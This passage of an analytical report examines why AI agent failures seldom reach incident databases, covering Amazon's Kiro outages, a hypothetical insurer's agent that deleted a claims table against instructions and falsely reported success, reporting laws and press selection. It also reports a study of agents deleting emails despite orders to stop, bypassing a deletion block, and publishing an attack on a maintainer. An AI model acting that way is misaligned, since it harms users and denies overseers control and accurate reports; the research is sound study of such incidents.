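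The AI Incident Database's editors ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. Amazon's argument that the same thing could happen with any tool does not show that it probably would have. An engineer with the same excessive permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might well have chosen a less drastic repair. It is also unclear whether Kiro misbehaved, because the public accounts do not include the engineers' instructions. If they left it to decide how to fix a problem, deleting the environment may have been a bad decision that was still within its permitted scope.

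The entry in the OECD's monitor, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), classifies the event as an incident, describes a malfunction of Kiro, and mentions at least two outages. It notes that Amazon blamed user error but treats the agent's actions as central, so it contradicts the company's account of whether AI was responsible.

A second dispute followed in March, when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents within a week. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document for a meeting about them originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter. The reference was removed before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

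Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. By this account, the incident involving the tool would not be misbehaviour by an agent, because a person acted on the bad advice.

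The deleted reference may have been an accurate finding that somebody wanted to suppress, or a first guess that turned out to be wrong. The published evidence fits either explanation. Either way, an employee who later read only the final document would not know that anybody had suspected AI.

Databases miss events inside companies, but they can also overstate AI's role in the events they record. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the March outages to code changes made with AI and says the outages affected AWS. Amazon denies both claims. If Amazon is right, the entry describes a larger AI failure than the one that occurred.

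### Writing it down

By lunchtime the insurer's claims table is complete again, and the analyst has little reason to spend another half hour on paperwork. She may only tell her team in a chat message. Then nobody files a bug ticket, and the event disappears from view when people forget the conversation or the company deletes old messages.

An agent's mistake may leave even less trace if somebody stops it early. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which makes code-review software, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's database if the team had released it. Loker was describing faulty code, not disobedience, but a reviewer could catch an agent's unauthorised change in the same way. The only evidence might then be a comment on the rejected code, which nobody would think to count as an incident.

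Suppose the analyst does open a ticket, titled "Claims table: data loss, restored". The form requires a severity level. Companies commonly base these levels on business impact, such as how many customers a fault affected, how long it lasted and how much it cost. The insurer uses four levels, and this event belongs in the lowest because no customer lost service and all the data was restored.

That rating makes sense for deciding whom to wake at night, but it is a poor guide to what the agent did. If the backup had failed, the same disobedience by the agent would have received the top rating. An outside analyst who asked for all serious incidents would therefore receive this one only if the backup had failed. The insurer may also require a written investigation only for the top two levels, in which case this event would not get the investigation needed to reveal the agent's role.

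A company can investigate incidents regardless of how much harm they did. Amazon says its internal review process, called Correction of Error, examines incidents whatever their effect on customers, and that it began requiring peer review for access to live systems after the Cost Explorer interruption. Investigating a small event can therefore lead to improvements. But if the investigators attribute the event to access controls, the record won't help anyone counting agent failures.

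The insurer's form also requires the analyst to choose a cause from a menu: hardware, software fault, configuration, human error or outside supplier. None of these describes an agent that acted against its instructions. She selects "configuration" because the change she made was to a permission. A colleague might file an identical event under "software fault" or "human error", so similar cases end up in different categories. Searching the free text would recover some of them, but at an insurer a search for "agent" mostly returns records about people who sell policies.

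The ticket may stay in the system for years, while the insurer keeps the detailed logs for only 30 days because they take up storage and contain customers' personal information. Six months later, an outside analyst with full access to what remains would find this:

| Question | Answer in the ticket | Where the full answer was |
|---|---|---|
| Did the insurer lose data, and did it recover it? | Yes to both | The ticket |
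| What deleted the rows? | No answer | Database and agent logs, erased after 30 days |
| Did the agent have an instruction not to touch the table? | No answer | The agent's prompt, which an employee has since rewritten |
| Did the agent report its work accurately? | No answer | The agent's session log, erased after 30 days |
| How many other clean-ups went well? | No answer | Run history, erased after 30 days |

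Without the first answer, the ticket doesn't show that AI was involved. The next two answers would establish whether the agent misbehaved and misreported, and the last would give the exposure needed to calculate a rate. If the analyst had attached the prompt and the session log to the ticket, the company might have kept every answer but the last, but she had no reason to expect that anyone would want either.

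Keeping logs only briefly does the most harm when companies discover failures late. OpenAI's September 2026 disclosures included an incident that it found only after 22 days. A company that erased its logs after two weeks would have had no logs of it left to examine. If nobody had noticed the insurer's missing claims until the following spring, the analyst could have established that the rows were gone but probably not what had removed them.

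Even people who deliberately save their sessions can lose important details. In about 9,100 (44%) of the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the record does not identify which agent the developer was using. Most of the sessions came from SpecStory, a tool for saving conversations with coding agents, and its exports do not record which model was behind the agent. Tang and colleagues therefore did not compare failure rates between models, although they had thousands of complaints. An insurer's general-purpose database log is likely to contain less detail.

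At the end of the year, a regulator might ask the insurer for a list of every incident involving AI. The staff could search the ticket system in good faith, find the lost table recorded under "configuration" at the lowest severity, and leave it off the list.

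## What companies disclose and what the law makes them report

If the insurer's analyst had traced the deletion to the agent, attached the prompt and session log to her ticket, and recorded that the agent had disobeyed an instruction, the event would have passed the filters inside the company. It still could not have entered a public database until someone told an outsider.

### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to tell

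Publishing an account of the deletion would be risky for the insurer. A customer with a disputed claim could cite it in court as evidence that the company's records are unreliable, and other customers might wonder what else the agent had changed. The contract with the agent's supplier might forbid the insurer from publishing details of how the product performs. Until somebody fixes the permissions on the shared service account, a public description of the fault would also help an attacker.

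The people who decide what to disclose may have something to lose personally. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* describes a survey by the security vendor Trellix, which asked 600 chief information security officers about insider incidents, meaning those that involve employees, other trusted users or AI agents. 69% worried about their own liability, and 92% said their accountability for such incidents had grown over the year. This worry gives them a reason to play down what went wrong, though it doesn't prove that they hide anything.

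The insurer has already learned from its mistake, so a published account would mainly help other companies that run the same agent, some of them competitors. A reporting system can try to make it easier for companies to speak up, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, describes a conflict in designing one. Learning from mistakes depends on people volunteering them, and people will hesitate to report to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability, with aviation's voluntary reporting as one model for the learning system.

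Companies can already share AI incidents confidentially through a site launched by the non-profit MITRE, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The examples given are malicious acts such as tampering with a model or cloning a voice, so an incident in which an agent deletes a table with no attacker involved may not belong there. Even if it did, a public database would have nothing to record from a confidential report.

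Companies are more likely to disclose an incident when they can't count on keeping it secret. Someone outside the company may already have published the story, as Jason Lemkin had when Replit's chief executive responded to him. Employees may talk to journalists, as they did before Amazon gave its own account of the Cost Explorer interruption. A manager who expects a leak may prefer to publish first and choose the wording. The law may also require a report.

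A company that sells AI agents may also gain the trust of customers and regulators by reporting its own failures, which may be one reason OpenAI set up a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. An insurer that uses agents to work on its databases would gain less, because few people choose an insurer based on how those agents behave.

In the insurer's case, no outsider saw the deletion, few employees know about it, and customers would not reward the company for publishing it. The event would stay private even if nobody decided to conceal it. Unless a law requires a report, the company may never consider telling anyone.

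### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, have to describe in public filings the risks that a reasonable investor would care about, and they may be liable for misstatements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with the incident databases.

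The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and AIM, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and merged duplicates. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system in at least one of the incidents. They then used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. A human coder's labels for 100 incidents and 100 passages closely matched the main model's.

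Most incidents dropped out of the comparison. In 6,771 of them, no company involved filed with the SEC, and in another 329 the company lacked a suitable filing before or after the event. For the remaining 1,901, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether a company involved had named that type of risk before the incident, and whether it named the risk or reported the incident afterwards:

| What the company disclosed | Incidents | Share |
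|---|---|---|
| The type of risk, both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| The type of risk or the incident, only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| The type of risk, only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies reported the incident itself in a filing in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. In another 23, they revised an existing warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

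Companies disclosed little even about the 845 incidents in the first row. An incident could be counted there if the company had written one sentence saying that its AI might produce inaccurate results. Allmendinger and colleagues used two models to check the warnings for 94 of these incidents. Each model classified 89 of the warnings as describing the kind of harm that occurred. One model classified 43 of the warnings as either general statements about the company's AI or statements about a different system. Investors who read these warnings would have learned that AI can go wrong, but they would seldom have learned of an actual incident.

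These warnings have become much more common. The share of incidents whose type of risk went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies rarely added a warning in response to their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company starting to name a type of risk, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Of the 972 cases, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies added AI to their lists of risks at about the same time.

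Disclosure also varied with the kind of harm. Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. An agent's deletion of a table would be a system failure, the kind disclosed more often. But the insurer did not build the agent, and companies that only deployed an AI system had disclosed the risk in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that provided the system.

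A large company may also treat a failure as too small to matter to investors. Amazon's filings had named the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident is rarely important to investors in a company that large, especially when AI is not its main business. By that standard, an agent could delete many tables without Amazon needing to tell its shareholders.

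Disclosing nothing can be legally safer for a company than disclosing a little. Allmendinger and colleagues note that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still enforce the duty to disclose. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened may mislead investors. The SEC has settled such charges with Altaba (formerly Yahoo), Facebook and the publisher Pearson.

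The 1.7% figure covers only securities filings, so a company that explained its failure in a blog post or on social media would still count as not having reported it. The comparison also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was involved in more of the 9,001 incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

A more basic limit is that every incident in the comparison was already public. A company whose only agent failure reached the press would look identical to one with the same public failure and 99 private ones. The 1.7% is therefore not an inclusion probability, and it does not imply that about 57 hidden incidents lie behind each one a company reports, because the other 98.3% were also public by some other route. Allmendinger and colleagues show how seldom companies tell investors about failures that outsiders already know of, but they cannot tell from their data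 how many failures outsiders never learned about.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from AIAAC's records for 2023 and 2024 and found that the developers of AI systems and the organisations that adopt them report too little. According to the paper, its sample therefore missed or underrepresented incidents that arise from internal processes.

### Who has to report to whom

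Some laws require companies to report AI incidents specifically. Others cover IT failures in general and could therefore apply to an agent's mistakes:

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | National authority or the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | The AI Office |
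| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety incident | State authorities |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major IT incident | Financial supervisor |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Operators of essential and other important services | Significant incident | National cybersecurity authority or response team |
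| US securities rule on cyber incidents | Listed companies | Material cybersecurity incident | The public |

Only the US securities rule requires companies to report directly to the public. The other six create records that an authority holds, so a company could fully comply with the law and still leave the AI Incident Database with nothing to record. Authorities may publish some of what they receive, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish companies' reports under the AI Act.

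### The EU AI Act

Article 73 mainly concerns harm that has already happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider generally has up to 15 days to report after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

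A deployer that notices a serious incident has to tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A report about an agent used inside a company therefore usually has to go through the agent's provider before it reaches an authority, and the provider can report only what the deployer tells it or what it can see for itself.

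The insurer's deletion would not meet the threshold. Software that removes duplicate customer entries is unlikely to be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples of systems that could cause reportable harm, and the insurer's agent makes no decisions of that kind. Under the guidance, the agent's unexpected behaviour would be a malfunction, but a malfunction must be reported only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. The loss of essential records counts as an irreversible disruption only if nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them, and the analyst restored the claims table the next morning.

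If the backup had failed, the same deletion would have come closer to the threshold and received a higher rating in the insurer's own ticket system. Recovery time can also matter. Under the draft guidance, a provider that still cannot tell after two days whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible should submit an initial report. A slow recovery could therefore lead to an official record even if all the data were eventually restored.

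Disputes over the cause can arise here too. The draft guidance excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. If an employee gave the agent more access than it needed, the supplier could argue that the employee caused the loss. Amazon made a similar argument about Kiro and the badly set permissions.

Article 73 would help preserve the evidence if a report were required. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the AI system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance mentions changes to the configuration and log files. Without a reporting requirement, this protection doesn't apply, and the insurer can correct the permissions the same afternoon and let its logs expire after 30 days.

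The European Union changed the timetable for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover start on 2 August 2028.

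The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III and does not mention Article 73. Article 73, which contains the duty to report, is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed part includes Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk and therefore who has to report. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before December 2027, although a regulator could take a different view.

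Many agents may stay outside the rules after that date, because the high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. Financial services, critical infrastructure and medical devices have their own reporting rules. Taylor Wessing explains that in those sectors Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. An insurer would therefore normally consult the financial rules first.

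Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 could apply to AI developers' private use of their own models, which outsiders have little chance of observing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers who follow the voluntary code of practice for meeting their obligations commit to tracking, documenting, reporting and correcting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. If a developer's unreleased agent caused serious harm, the AI Office could learn about it even if no customer had used the model. The insurer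 would have no duty under Article 55 because it provides no model, and the company that developed the model behind the insurer's agent might never hear of the deletion.

### State laws for AI developers

The laws in California and New York cover even fewer companies. Mengesha and colleagues say these laws apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires developers to tell the public about an incident.

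California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the triggers involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. One is closer to misbehaviour and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without identifying details. The public would then know how many incidents were reported, but would probably have too little information to match them with database entries.

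New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. Neither state's law would apply to the insurer, because it does not develop advanced models. A developer whose own agent deleted an internal table would normally have nothing to report either if an engineer restored the table the next day. The insurer's agent wrongly claimed that its clean-up had succeeded, but this is far less serious than deception that points to a catastrophe.

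Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU and these two states that required or encouraged AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. That requirement covers what a system writes, so it probably would not apply to an agent that deletes company data. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by the non-profit Future Society for a national US database where companies could report AI incidents.

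### Rules for IT failures in general

The insurer is more likely to have duties under laws not written with AI in mind. Under DORA, financial firms in the EU must record all their IT incidents but report only the major ones to their supervisor. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as how many clients it affected, how long it interrupted a service, what data the firm lost and how much the incident cost. The insurer would probably have to record the deletion, but losing a table that was restored before any customer noticed would fall far short of a major incident.

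DORA may therefore do more to get events recorded than to make them public. Even then, a supervisor who saw the cause listed as "configuration" would not learn that an AI agent was involved.

The claims table also contained personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats accidental loss or destruction of such data as a breach and requires the company to document it. The company must also notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The insurer could reasonably rely on that exception because it recovered all the data and no claim was delayed.

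NIS2 covers sectors such as energy, transport and health care. Unlike Article 73, it can require a report because of what might have happened. An incident is significant if it has caused "or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption, according to the test quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance. Suppose a hospital's agent deleted the live appointment system and a technician restored it within minutes. The hospital might still have to report the deletion if it could have stopped treatment. Deleting a minor internal table would not meet the test, whether or not anyone restored it.

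In the United States, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers unauthorised events on a company's information systems. An agent exceeding its instructions might count as such an event even without an attacker, although the company could argue that the agent's account had permission to delete the data. In the insurer's case, the rule would not require disclosure either way, because a table missing for one night would not be important to a reasonable investor.

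*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC specify which AI incidents are material. Its examples include systematic model failures, major service outages and errors that a company must correct for many customers. Such a list would make it harder for a company to overlook a large AI failure just because it did not resemble a cyberattack. The list would still leave out the insurer's deletion, which affected no customers.

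None of these rules would clearly require the insurer to tell an outsider what its agent did. Legislators have good reason to set high thresholds, because an authority that received a report of every restored table would struggle to find the serious cases. But the thresholds mostly depend on how much harm was done, so misbehaviour that someone undoes in time usually falls below them.

### How four incidents in 2026 became public

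Four incidents from 2026 give some idea of how long disclosure takes when outside parties are involved:

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Days |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | 30 July | Over three months for the earliest |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | September | Three months |
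| Gemini's entry into three companies | May | September | Four months |

The quickest disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced the break-in three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found only on 20 July, after that announcement, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face did not need to wait for OpenAI, because the intruders had compromised Hugging Face's own production systems.

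Anthropic disclosed its incidents itself. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The interval includes the time Anthropic took to discover the breaches, so it does not show how long the company waited to disclose them. Outsiders can judge how promptly a company disclosed an incident only if it also publishes the date of discovery, as OpenAI did for some of its cases.

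Help Net Security reports that an AI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including files that were not public. No personal medical information is believed to have been exposed. The access was serious, but patients had no obvious reason to notice it or complain, so any early warning had to come from the government or the agent's operator.

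These delays don't show how long an ordinary company would take to disclose an incident. All four incidents involved AI developers' agents, whose failures attract the press and regulators, and all four affected outside organisations with their own systems and records. Neither was true of the insurer's deletion. The comparison is also biased towards quick disclosures, because it can include only incidents that were public by early October 2026. It would miss an agent's break-in from May that took a year to become public, as well as any that stayed secret.

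## Which disclosed events reach the news and the databases

Suppose the insurer's engineers do describe the deletion on the company's technical blog. To enter a database, the event would still have to be found and fit that database's definition of an incident. AIM would need a press report. The AI Incident Database could accept the blog post itself, but only if a contributor found it.

Such a post would be rare. Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer publicly responds to an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the 163 tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the editors' definition of a response. Some of these recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, and others quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator. Only five reports were official statements a company had made on its own initiative.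 One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Most entries rest on press coverage, so whether the insurer's table reached the database would depend largely on whether a journalist wrote about it.

### What makes an AI failure news

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, expect the press to favour AI incidents that are new, stir emotions, centre on a person or cause measurable harm such as a death, and to give less coverage to technical incidents in which nobody dies. Richards and colleagues likewise think surprising or controversial events are the most likely to appear, and add that the AIID's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media. Incidents at famous companies probably get more coverage too, because readers already have an opinion of the company.

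The insurer's deletion has none of these advantages. An agent deleting a live database was new in July 2025, when it happened to Jason Lemkin, but by late 2026 journalists have seen the story before. No customer lost money or waited for a payment, so journalists have no victim to interview. Few readers outside the insurer's home market know its name. If the company is Czech and its engineers post about the deletion in Czech, most AIID contributors will never see it, although Mengesha and colleagues report that some use machine translation to follow foreign sources.

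Good evidence doesn't make up for these disadvantages. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police recovered no images, according to Richards and colleagues, but parents organised meetings, legislators responded and British media covered the story. The insurer, by contrast, has a database log and a backup that show what happened to its table, but nobody outside the company has any reason to demand an explanation.

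Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held in March 2025. Of these incidents, 39% harmed members of the public going about their ordinary lives, 35% harmed users of the AI system, and 34% harmed vulnerable people, such as children or the poor. These groups overlap. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of incidents. Tesla crashes accounted for 41 incidents, and scams, nearly all using deepfakes, accounted for another 44.

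The researchers also describe six typical kinds of incident: harmful content on social media, Tesla crashes, language models that other businesses offer to the public, government uses such as policing, deepfakes on social media, and deepfake scams. None of the six involves an agent failing on a company's internal systems. This is partly because companies ran fewer agents before March 2025, but such failures would also have been hard for journalists to find.

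These shares describe what is in the database and don't show how the press selects stories. Large technology companies run some of the most widely used AI systems, so they might well account for 35% or more of all incidents. Richards and colleagues could not measure the effect of press selection because they had no list of events compiled independently of the press.

Contributors' interests also affect which incidents are included. Seven of the incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this reflects the choices of a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is a poor measure of press interest. One prolific contributor told the researchers about stopping the search for articles when new ones add nothing interesting or time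 runs out.

Press attention also moves from one kind of failure to another. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), then business students at George Washington University, grouped the AIID's reports by topic in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a post on the database's blog that had not been peer-reviewed. They found that substantial coverage began around 2015, when robots and self-driving cars were prominent. By 2019, coverage had shifted from robot accidents to subjects with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged. Self-driving cars remained prominent throughout. The number of reports fell in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to limits in data collection rather than fewer incidents.

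News coverage of agent failures could decline as it did for robot accidents. The first deletions of live databases made headlines, but later ones may get less attention even if they become more common. A falling incident count would then partly reflect journalists' loss of interest.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes grew as a share of coverage, some shrank, and others came and went. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises.

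According to *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation of the OECD's monitoring system, AIM, the number of reported incidents is increasing but has remained stable relative to all the AI-related events that the system detects in the news. The growth could therefore come from more news about AI, or from wider use that produces both more failures and more news.

### When entries and events do not match

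Even for events that reach the press, the number of entries may be too high or too low. AIM adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. To reduce duplicates, the software compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and uses a language model to decide whether to merge them. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or years afterwards. If an agent deleted a customer's data in March, the customer sued in June and a court ruled the following year, one deletion could produce three entries.

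AIM also picks up general stories, such as articles about a trend or a possible weakness, that do not describe a particular event. Mengesha and colleagues saw the effect in both databases when they looked for entries to set beside their estimates of chatbot failures over suicide and self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
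| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |

Matching AIM entries rose almost tenfold, but removing duplicates and general stories left one case in 2024 and three in 2025. Of the twelve AIID entries for 2025, three reported safety tests in which researchers had drawn harmful answers from chatbots and three were general stories, which left six individual cases. Individual cases tripled in both databases, but the numbers are so small that a few more articles could have changed the result.

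A general story can also make a count too low, because one entry may represent thousands of cases. A language model estimated that the AIID's twelve entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two general stories, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters designed to promote harm. Removing such stories gives a better count of documented cases but discards evidence that the problem is common.

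One AIM entry of this kind, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers press reports about the study of misbehaving AI systems by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. It records the nearly 700 cases found in the study as one incident. The entry lists 15 articles from 27 and 28 March 2026, seven of them in Greek, so AIM reaches beyond the English-language press. AIM's software labelled 14 of the articles as describing an incident and the other as describing a hazard, on the grounds that the article reported no direct harm.

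The study includes the Amazon Web Services outage involving the coding agent Kiro. That outage also has its own AIM entry, so AIM covers it twice, while hundreds of less famous cases share a single entry.

Overcounting and undercounting are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect different kinds of event. Duplicates are most likely for events that journalists cover repeatedly, such as deaths that lead to lawsuits. Cases too minor for a separate article are more likely to be lost within a general story. If the insurer's deletion ever reached AIM, it would probably be as one of several hundred cases in a study.

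### Searching social media

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to find AI misbehaviour without relying on press reports. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or a strong reaction, and included either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. They chose X partly because Lemkin had reported the Replit deletion there first.

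The search returned 3,391,950 posts. An inexpensive language model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. The researchers call these transcripts, but they had told the model to keep borderline posts, so many showed no misbehaviour. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and gave it a score from 0 to 9. A claim without evidence scored 2 at most, and a post scored no more than 4 if an ordinary error remained a plausible explanation. The researchers counted posts that scored at least 5. There were 895 of these, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents:

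| Score | What the post had to show | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence that an ordinary error was the less likely explanation, but with gaps, doubts about credibility or only minor behaviour | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
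| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or users intend. However, not all 698 incidents meet that definition, because the count includes cases where an AI system only acted against someone's wishes or only concealed something. In many of the incidents, the system disobeyed instructions. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Another was blocked from deleting files and found a different way to delete them. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the volunteer who maintained the library rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

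Two experts also scored 52 posts to test the method. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the model's scores agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves. This is good agreement, but the sample was small and the researchers had picked it to include clear examples. Only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5. If the model wrongly gave that score to one irrelevant post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 posts that scored 5 would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts could not rule this out.

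The scoring also leaves out real misbehaviour. The model had instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, so it would reject many cases in which an agent broke a rule because it had misunderstood or forgotten it. A count of misbehaviour would include those cases regardless of the cause.

To remove duplicates, the researchers grouped posts that described an event in similar language. They then merged groups that had similar enough texts and involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, and they checked 14 viral incidents by hand. The 60-day window catches late posts that might be counted as new events under AIM's four-day window. But it could also merge separate incidents in which two users' agents deleted data in much the same way.

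The most striking result is the increase over five months:

| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents scoring at least 5, without duplicates | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts combining AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Incidents increased almost three times as fast as posts about misbehaving AI. If people had merely begun to talk more about the subject, the two should have increased at about the same rate, so growing interest is less likely to explain the whole rise. But this doesn't show that agents became more prone to misbehave. People probably used agents more, since several more capable models came out during those months, as did OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. Users may also have become better at attaching evidence, which would raise scores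 without any change in what agents did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all these possibilities. They cannot calculate a rate because they have no figures for how many interactions went well.

Their evidence also depends on who chose to post and what they showed. A screenshot can be fake or omit an earlier message in which the user asked for the behaviour. Links to shared conversations are harder to forge, but they rarely show an agent working in a terminal or on a company's systems. Users of X are more likely than most people to work in technology, so coding agents are probably overrepresented. Confidentiality may prevent people who use agents at work from sharing what they see. The researchers believe the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest.

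The study shows that the news misses many events that people have already made public. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, though they do not say how small. Some of those incidents may not qualify for the database, since its editors require harm or a near miss and an agent can disobey without causing either.

The study reveals less about private deployment. Among the harms it discusses, the clearest case inside a large company is Kiro, which the public learned about from the Financial Times. The search on X probably found posts about the newspaper's report rather than a screenshot from an Amazon engineer.

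### Combining many kinds of source

Kumar and colleagues combined 17 kinds of source for their Agent Incident Registry instead of searching one platform. Its 487 records, which cover disclosures up to 5 September 2026, fall into four classes:

| Class of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that somebody disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
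| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

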